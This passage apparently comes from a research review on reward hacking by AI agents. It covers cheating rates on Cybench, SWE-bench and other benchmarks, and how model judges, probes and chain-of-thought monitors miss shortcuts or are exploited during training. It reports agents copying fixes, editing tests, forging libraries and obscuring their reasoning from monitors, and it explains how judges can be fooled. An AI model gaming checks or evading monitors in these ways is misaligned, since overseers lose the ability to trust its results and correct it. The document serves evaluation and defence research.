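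Newer models may be better at finding answers. In CAISI's logs, which included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, only o3 and GPT-5 had cheated successfully. But capability alone is a weak explanation, because Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's solve rate and how often it tried to cheat. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model in both audits. Neither audit found it cheating successfully, but it also solved nothing in the Dreadnode test without rules.

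Tools probably matter more. CAISI's agents could reach the internet only through a command line or a Python program, while Dreadnode's had dedicated tools for searching the web and retrieving pages. Of the 167 runs in which Dreadnode's agents tried to cheat, 161 involved the web.

The instructions had the clearest measured effect. The 37.1% comes from runs in which agents had no instruction against looking for solutions, so most of these agents violated the test's purpose without breaking a stated rule. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and again with a severe one that listed forbidden actions, with automatic failure as the penalty.

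| Instruction | Successes with cheating | Average pass rate without cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Short prohibition | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Severe warning | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

With the severe warning, the rate is close to the 3.4% that Stein and colleagues found. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that standard instructions in other evaluations may already have suppressed some cheating. This could explain much of the gap, but they did not test this explanation on the earlier runs.

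Errors in the audits are unlikely to account for the whole gap. If the true prevalence in Stein and colleagues' data had been 37.1%, they would have missed about 91% of the shortcuts. If it had been 3.4% in Dreadnode's data, the audit would have had to flag more than a third of the honest successes. Such a high rate of false alarms would be surprising, because people reviewed the unresolved cases and validated flagged actions. Nobody can divide the gap exactly among these causes, because the audits differed in several ways and only Kouremetis and colleagues isolated the effect of one difference, the instructions.

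Correcting for cheating changes how the models compare. Without any instruction, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed ten of the 23 challenges, but two of GPT-5.4's solutions were clean, compared with nine of Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 20, 15 of them cleanly. Anthropic had reported a pass rate near 100% for this model and called Cybench saturated. Each model attempted each challenge only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that differences of up to four challenges could be due to chance.

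The corrected score can also understate what a model can do. Without a prohibition on cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges but cheated on 11 of them, so removing the flagged successes left it with a score of eight. With the short prohibition, it passed 20 without cheating, so it could evidently solve most of the challenges itself. To measure capability, an evaluator therefore has to block or forbid the shortcut and run the task again, as Anthropic did for the leaked BrowseComp answers.

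### Cheating rates by model

The most current rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking benchmark gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated across 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

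| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
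| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | InternetUA |

Gray Swan's definition is broad. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was harmful, but it differs from copying a bug fix, so the rates don't directly measure how common shortcuts are on a coding benchmark.

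*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports different results for two of these models on another benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, adding a line that described it as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A model that rarely cheats on a test it recognises may therefore cheat more in ordinary work. Some flags on Fable 5.2 first looked like grader errors, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its code.

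AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating rates for somewhat older models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits. 茄子 (2026) gives AISI's figures by model in *最新安全评估报告*. The Dreadnode study also tested three of these models and, like AISI, counted attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded.

| Model | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, short prohibition | Dreadnode, severe warning | AISI |
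|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 9.1% |

A flag rate is a lower bound on cheating only if missed shortcuts outnumber false alarms. With a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%, a flag rate of 14.1% would correspond to a true prevalence of 12.1%. If the false rejection rate were 1%, the true prevalence would be 16.6%. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. This interpretation is more plausible because AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. CAISI's claim of a lower bound is safer, since people confirmed every successful case.

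For coding, *Coding or Cheating?* covers several models from 2026 but gives no corrected scores. It records attempts to cheat on 20 difficult tasks in an environment without network access or later commits, where agents could not find the answer. Nearly every model made such attempts, concentrated on the hardest tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded pattern was inspecting installed packages for a task about a build failure, which the paper considers ordinary engineering. On Cybench without instructions, the same model had attempted to cheat on 65.2% of the challenges, more than any other model. Some coding benchmarks do leak answers. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an analysis by Datacurve, the developer of DeepSWE, which attributed 18–25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro to fixes found in the repository's history.

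The prevalence of cheating can also change within a single evaluation if agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the shared record of submissions was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. If a judge missed 20% of cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of honest work, cheats would make up 9% of the attempts it accepted in the first situation and 77% in the second.

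### Why a second judge helps less than it seems

Evaluators often try to reduce errors by adding judges. CAISI, for instance, used three different models and counted a detection if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. If two judges erred independently and each missed 20% of shortcuts, both would miss only 4%. In general, the share that both miss is

a² + ρa(1 − a)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same shortcuts. The same formula, with r in place of a, gives the share of honest attempts that both judges flag.

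The table shows the effect of adding a second judge with the same error rates. The last column assumes a prevalence of 1%.

| Rule for flagging an attempt | Correlation | Shortcuts accepted | Honest attempts flagged | False alarms among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 20% | 5% | 86% |
| Both judges must flag it | 0 | 36% | 0.25% | 28% |
| Both judges must flag it | 0.5 | 28% | 2.6% | 78% |
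| Either judge may flag it | 0 | 4% | 9.75% | 91% |
| Either judge may flag it | 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% | 89% |

Requiring both judges to agree before flagging a solution would eliminate most false alarms if their errors were independent. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, more than three-quarters of the flags would still be wrong.

Software engineers have found that developing programs separately does not make their errors independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

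Judges' errors can coincide simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all shortcuts are so blatant that judges never miss them, and each judge independently misses 40% of the rest. Each judge's overall false acceptance rate is 20%, but both judges miss 8% of the shortcuts, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all shortcuts. If the record omits the only evidence of a shortcut, such as the command that opened the later commit in submission C, adding judges who see the same record doesn't help.

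Language models may also share mistakes because they learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

Two earlier results suggest that judges of shortcuts also tend to make the same errors. In *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each disagreed with the human label on six of 25 hard cases, and five of those cases were the same. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share only one or two. In TRACE, the three best judges all flagged the same 3.5% of honest conversations. Judges with independent errors would each have had to flag about a third of the honest conversations, on average, to overlap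 that much.

A checker that works differently from the judge can add more than a second model judge. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and phrases. The program works equally well at any point in a transcript, but it also reports commands that read a flag as part of a legitimate attack. The judge can often identify these as legitimate from the context. The judge re-evaluated the transcripts where their results differed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

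However, they automatically accepted a verdict if the judge and the program agreed, so a disguised search for the answer could get past both without a person ever checking it. An evaluator could estimate how often this happens by having people read a random sample of the attempts that both had accepted. If the readers found no shortcuts in 300 attempts, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted attempts contained a shortcut that a human reader would recognise.

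## Do judges stay reliable when solvers are rewarded for passing them?

The formulas for correcting a score treat a judge's error rates as fixed, but those rates can change if developers use the judge's verdicts as a training reward.

Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20 of 100 attempts at the leap-year task. In 18 of them it edits the tests, which the judge always flags, and in 2 it copies the maintainers' fix, which the judge always accepts. The false acceptance rate is 2 of 20, or 10%. Training then penalises the edits and rewards the copying. If the edits disappear and the copying continues, the false acceptance rate rises to 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Testing the judge on attempts collected before training can't predict this rise, because training changes the mix of shortcuts.

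### Early warnings

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an extreme case. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared a model's responses with a reference answer and rewarded those it judged correct. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving the problems and wrote only a phrase that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge accepted it.

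Zhao and colleagues then gave various judges ten responses without any content, some of them a single punctuation mark, to questions from five collections.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, on average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% |

On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people (kappa 0.88), so a conventional accuracy test would not have revealed the flaw. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the 72B model's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, which they labelled as incorrect. The retrained model rejected nearly all the empty responses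 and agreed with people better than before.

Newer judges can still have such flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty answer on two judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one kind on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5%.

In another early result, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever a monitor found reward hacking in its written reasoning. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), the monitor detected the hacking at first, but the model then learned to obscure its reasoning. The monitor no longer detected the hacking, although the gap between the model's scores on the provided tests and on held-out tests showed that it continued.

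Later work suggests that reasoning can become less informative even if nobody penalises it directly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained on faulty rewards, which hacked at least 59% of the time on coding and at least 93% on two other tasks. Monitors that read the reasoning mostly missed the hacks, which appeared only in the output. The reasoning either looked compliant or shrank to short, uninformative phrases. Monitors did better when the reasoning still included draft code, but a judge that can see the submission would have the code anyway.

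### Training against a judge and a probe

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports the most detailed experiments. Wong, Engels and Nanda built three training environments, each with a known loophole.

| Environment | Intended task | Shortcut that the reward allows |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | Replace the function that runs the tests |
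| Medical chat | Give advice consistent with a physician's | Agree with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph about a famous person | Invent facts |

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its written reasoning turned off. They used GRPO, a method that draws several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. They did not prompt the model to cheat, but without a monitor all ten coding runs ended in reward hacking, meaning that shortcuts outnumbered correct solutions.

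The researchers then added one of two monitors, either a model judge (Qwen3 235B) or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being trained instead of its text. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% on validation data and penalised each flagged response. Most coding runs still learned to hack. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

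The shortcuts also looked different when the judge was present:

| Feature | Share of shortcuts without a monitor | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
| Labelled test examples in the output | 5% | 21% |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken or inefficient | 42% | 6% |

The judge was slightly less accurate on shortcuts with either of the first two features, and more accurate on those with an admission. Its prompt already included instructions to focus on what the response did and not to trust explanations, so a warning was not enough. However, the correlations are all weak, and no single feature accounts for the judge's failure.

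The probe failed in two stages. The model first took shortcuts that the probe had never recognised. Later the model's internal activations shifted, and the probe gave lower scores to text it would previously have flagged.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Wong and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters by simulating monitors, which they did by reversing a random share of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at reducing hacking and at preserving what the model learned. The real judge was right in 86% of the validation cases.

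A model rewarded for passing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors, but not its random ones. A shortcut that passes because the judge tends to accept a certain kind of explanation will probably pass again, while one that passes by luck is no more likely to pass the next time.

The expected rewards show when honest work pays better. In the coding environment, passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and a flag costs 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, a shortcut earns on average

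3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking typically broke out, the model solved about 35% of problems honestly. The monitor also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, so an honest attempt earns about

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

With these rewards, the comparison reduces to a simple condition. If *s* is the solve rate, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, honest work pays better when

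a + r < s

The 90% monitor's errors add up to 20%, which is below 35%. At the model's initial solve rate of about 20%, shortcuts and honest attempts would have earned the same reward. The real judge missed 33% of the shortcuts in the validation data and flagged 3.5% of the honest responses, so its errors already added up to 36.5%. If the model then learns a shortcut that the judge nearly always accepts, *a* approaches 100%, and no solve rate is high enough to meet the condition. The condition is only a rough guide to what a model learns, since the simulated 70% monitor violates it by a wide margin but did no worse than the real monitors.

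Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and, with probability *p*, reversed every test result for a group of responses. A reversal turns the comparison within the group upside down, so the average learning signal is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times the correct one, before some technical limits on each update. At 20% noise, the signal is 60% as strong and still points in the right direction. The final scores were within one percentage point of noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and at 20% noise the loss could have been as large as 2.9 points.

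Plesner and colleagues do not claim that this tolerance extends to persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a model that predicted their results, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and to 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the two graders also differed in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of patterned errors.

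### Predicting which flaw a model will exploit

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the model sometimes produces a response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded responses it should yield at each training step:

exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts

They tested this on mathematics problems with 14 known kinds of empty or manipulative answer and 256 responses per step. In one run, the two main candidates were:

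| Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claim of correctness without a solution | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The judge was more likely to accept the claim of correctness, but the model produced the claim of authority more often. The claim of authority was predicted to become common first, at around step 82 and probably between steps 44 and 153. It did so at step 60.

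Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, a measure that combines how often the judge accepts a pattern with how often the model initially produces it. The first pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model initially produced most often in only 2. Exposure also correctly predicted the pattern in six further runs, which Lyu and colleagues designed so that exposure and one of its two factors would predict different patterns.

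A judge's accuracy on the model's normal answers was a poor guide to whether the model would learn to exploit it during training. One judge was 97.9% accurate and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted certain empty answers much more often.

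Fixing a single flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had previously taken over, but another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first pattern takes over. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced it.

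Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives a reward more weight if it is rare within its group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of responses, an accepted response in a group of eight has the weight

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems, judges initially accepted about 20% of responses, which gives each accepted response a weight of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, so the weight was about 0.7. An accepted trick therefore changes the model much more when honest success is rare.

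Lyu and colleagues had to make the patterns more common to study them. Beforehand, only 19 of about 175,000 responses by their 1.5-billion-parameter model showed any of the 14 patterns, and control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which available flaw a model will exploit first during training, but not how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training. The method also requires a list of possible flaws. For the leap-year task, an evaluator could sample the model's attempts before training, have people identify the shortcuts, and estimate the exposure of each kind.

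### Chance, amplification and intent

When a judge accepts bad work, the solver may have been lucky, training may have made the accepted kind of work more common, or the solver may have tailored its work to win the judge's approval. The evidence for these three explanations differs in strength.

There is good evidence that solvers can exploit a weak judge by chance, without learning to do it more often. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on problems with about three tests each and compared it with a copy trained on about a hundred different tests per problem. The weaker tests accepted wrong programs from the first steps, but the share of these false passes didn't grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two trained models differed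 by only 0.2 points on held-out problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and also found no growth in false passes in two other model families.

One possible reason is that the wrong programs had little in common. In the largest group, all 55 were different, so there was no single trick to repeat. However, the study used short tasks and checked solutions with tests instead of a model judge. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false acceptances sometimes made training collapse.

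There is strong evidence of amplification in small models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models on school mathematics with judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Late in training | Problems solved before training | After 150 steps |
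|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B as judge | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| The correct answers | – | – | 61% | 65% |

With an even smaller model, the 3B judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 27% to 86%. The judges did not change during training. The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A model can learn to produce such answers without information about the judge, since reinforcement alone can favour convincing mistakes. Wong and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues also observed amplification with other judges. These experiments do not show how large the effect is for the most capable models.

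There is little evidence that solvers deliberately tailor their writing to a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI optimiser that revised an agent's instructions. After detecting that the judge gave extra weight to certain terms, it changed the instructions so that every explanation would contain them. This is a single case, with no measured rate. *Gaming the Judge* showed that altered reasoning can mislead judges, but the researchers altered it themselves. METR's AI analysts adopted the viewpoints of the agents they reviewed, but this doesn't show that the agents had tailored their writing to the analysts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a line in the prompt identified a benchmark, so at least one current model adapts to being evaluated, in this case by behaving better.

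Selection during training can produce the added explanations in Wong and colleagues' coding runs without any intent, even though they could look deliberate. To test whether a trained model writes them deliberately, researchers could give it the same tasks with different descriptions of who will judge the work. If its explanations changed with the description, this would suggest that it was writing for the judge.

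### The case for imperfect judges

Wong and colleagues also found that better judges stay more reliable during training. Before training, GLM 5.1 was no more accurate on their coding data than Qwen3 235B (85% and 86%). But GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy during training, and the models trained with it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Wang likewise found that the larger judge within each of three model families was harder to fool. Size was a poor guide across families, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters varied widely in how easily they were fooled. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

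Switching judges after training is less effective, because responses that fool one judge often fool others. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could initially solve about half of the coding problems instead of a fifth, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, down from 100%. Training for twice as long barely changed the result. The drop fits both the expected-reward condition and Lyu and colleagues' finding that hard problems make an accepted trick more valuable.

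The strength of the penalty matters too. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. With the heaviest penalties, which rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers that avoided being flagged. Discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them kept the model's activations from shifting to evade the probe, but had no benefit when the judge did the flagging. Even discarding every true shortcut did not stop the hacking in four of ten runs, because some responses that replaced the tests also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data and continued to reinforce the hacking.

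Wong and colleagues applied several of these lessons together in the other two environments. They lowered the threshold to catch more shortcuts, used easier problems, and either chose a more capable judge or, for the probe, discarded flagged responses.

| Environment | Monitor | Effect of the simple version on hacking | Change with the improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 percentage points |
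| Medical chat | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Biography | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |

The changes are relative to training without a monitor. In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in the quality of the model's advice. In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated the hacking. An imperfect judge can therefore be worth using in training, although fixing the outcome check would remove the incentive to hack. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about, which let them measure every failure.

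In ordinary training, a monitor can deteriorate without any visible sign. In one coding run with a sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, and the number of flags fell almost to zero. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on shortcuts from earlier runs, its detection rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. A falling number of flags can therefore mean fewer shortcuts, a weaker monitor, or both. To find out which, an evaluator has to retest the monitor after training, on attempts labeled by people or by a check that was not part of the reward.

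## Can a task be designed so that a shortcut shows?

An evaluator can design a task so that a program can detect shortcuts, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. Researchers have tried four approaches: planting a shortcut and logging its use, removing shortcuts, running altered copies of the task, and attacking the checker to find and fix its weaknesses.

### Planting a shortcut and recording its use

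Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, put a wrapper around an existing task. The wrapper adds a small file system that contains shortcuts chosen by the designer, and every action of the agent goes through it. Each shortcut has a rule h that takes the agent's latest observation o and its action a:

h(o, a) = 1 if the action uses the shortcut, and 0 otherwise

They built 21 text games this way. In the single-player games, the agent could find a file with the solution, and in some it could also find a bug in the game's code. In Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the bug let a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into them.

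Twelve models used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one shortcut did not reliably predict its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of runs.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applies the idea to 89 realistic command-line tasks. A script copies each task's reference solution and tests into a folder named `admin`, with a note that explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them. The operating system logs every read or write of the planted files. Five models attempted each task once under each of five conditions, and the table shows how often they accessed the files.

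| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid exploiting a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access files with solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
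| Do not read the content of `admin` | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The most general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Roth and colleagues consider this warning the most realistic condition, because a designer who doesn't know about a loophole can't name it. Gemini's rate went up, but with one run per task, the increase could be due to chance.

Every flag records a real access, but the log misses any shortcut that nobody planted, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking. That holds only if opening the file counts as a hack, which is debatable in some cases. With no added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's content, but it had already run the scripts in it and reasoned that running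 them might be allowed. A log of one run also can't show whether the agent needed the file. However, the log doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, which Prasad and colleagues relied on when they planted shortcuts in data-modelling tasks.

The rates may not carry over to other kinds of cheating. Four of the five models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in a sample from ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% of those from EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

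In the leap-year task, an evaluator could put a copy of the maintainers' fix in a logged folder. The log would catch an agent that opened the copy, but it would miss submission C, which used the later commit in the repository's history. It would also miss submission B, the table of dates, which needs no hidden file. Logging changes to the test file would record D's edit, but it would also record an honest agent adding a test.

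An agent may also recognise a planted file and avoid it. Security researchers have the same problem with decoys for attackers, and *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists possible giveaways, such as files with nearly identical creation times. Current agents often miss the signs. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), an attacking agent obtained a planted fake value in 55 of 110 valid runs and questioned it in only seven. In ten runs the agent called something a decoy or trap, but in five of these it still reported a planted value as genuine. An agent can more easily learn to recognise a folder that has the same name in 89 public tasks, especially if those tasks end up in its training data.

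### Removing the shortcut

If an evaluator wants to measure skill rather than the tendency to cheat, it is simpler to make the shortcut impossible. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 731 software tasks. A leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351, so it could solve about two-thirds of them without copying.

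The new version closes four routes:

| Route to an undeserved pass | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Reading the fix in the repository's history | Remove the later commits |
| Downloading the fix | Block all network traffic except to the model itself |
| Editing the tests | Restore the test files before grading |
| Tampering with other software on the machine | Apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy and grade it there |

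The last measure caught an unexpected response to the network block. When some agents couldn't download a software library, they forged one outside their patch. Their work passed on the machine they had used but failed on the fresh copy, which didn't contain the forged library.

It is hard to tell how much these measures changed the scores, because Dan and colleagues also repaired tasks that had rejected correct solutions. In one task, the hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No system had solved it before, and all five solved it once the instructions were clear. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The eleven systems they tested solve between 87.2% and 99.4% of the remaining 642.

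SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark, gives a clearer estimate of the effect of leaks. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks code-hosting sites, hides test artifacts and refines 102 tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs should produce about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on the leaks.

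Both versions leave some shortcuts open. Pro Verified's list of blocked sites doesn't cover sites nobody thought to include. V2 avoids this by allowing only one connection, but it can't remove answers that a model memorised in training. The fresh copy also doesn't expose a forged library inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues audit patches for these separately. The tests remain imperfect too, since Rajan found hacks for 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks.

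Leaks can be common in training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 60 training environments that returned some form of the reference answer to the model, usually through feedback, tool results or error messages. In one, every failed submission returned the name and result of each hidden test. Other leaks came from the model's memory. In a betting task, the model won 61.8% of its bets on past cricket matches, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market, which suggests that it remembered some results from training.

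An evaluator can check for leaks in the environment without relying on an agent's behaviour. *EviCraft* (2026) does this in Minecraft with pairs of worlds that differ in one hidden fact, such as which of two sites has ore sealed behind a wall. A fixed script runs in both worlds, and if its actions differ, the agent's tools have leaked the fact. For the leap-year task, an evaluator could prepare two repositories that differ only in the content of the maintainers' fix and run the same search commands in both. Any difference in the output would show that the fix was still accessible.

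Removing the later commit stops C, restoring the test file stops D, and adding hidden dates stops B. The agents then have to write or remember the rule, or fail. But the result doesn't show whether they would have cheated if they could. Removing shortcuts may also not be enough on its own for training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a setup that cleaned the repository history and graded patches in a separate environment, but still used a model judge to examine the submissions that passed.

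### Running altered copies

When a system has memorised an answer, there is no file to delete or log access to, but an evaluator can test whether the system still succeeds after a change that shouldn't matter. This idea comes from *metamorphic testing*, which Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. For example, a tester may not know the exact sine of 1.234, but can check that the program gives the same result for π − 1.234, because the two sines must be equal.

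The Gregorian calendar repeats every 400 years, which gives a similar relation for any date d:

next day(d + 400 years) = next day(d) + 400 years

Submission B has 28 February 1900 in its table and returns 1 March. Its table doesn't include 28 February 2300, so it uses the old rule and returns 29 February. These answers violate the relation, so the tester can tell that the function is wrong without knowing which answer is correct. But D's unchanged function returns 29 February in both years. Both answers are wrong, yet they satisfy the relation, so passing such a test doesn't prove that a program is correct.

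Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used this approach to detect memorised cases in logic puzzles. A model reads descriptions of several trains, learns which ones travel east, and must write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, and the ordinary checker accepted this. The researchers then renamed the trains and cars, left their properties unchanged and checked the same answer again. A list of names fails this second check, while a general rule still passes.

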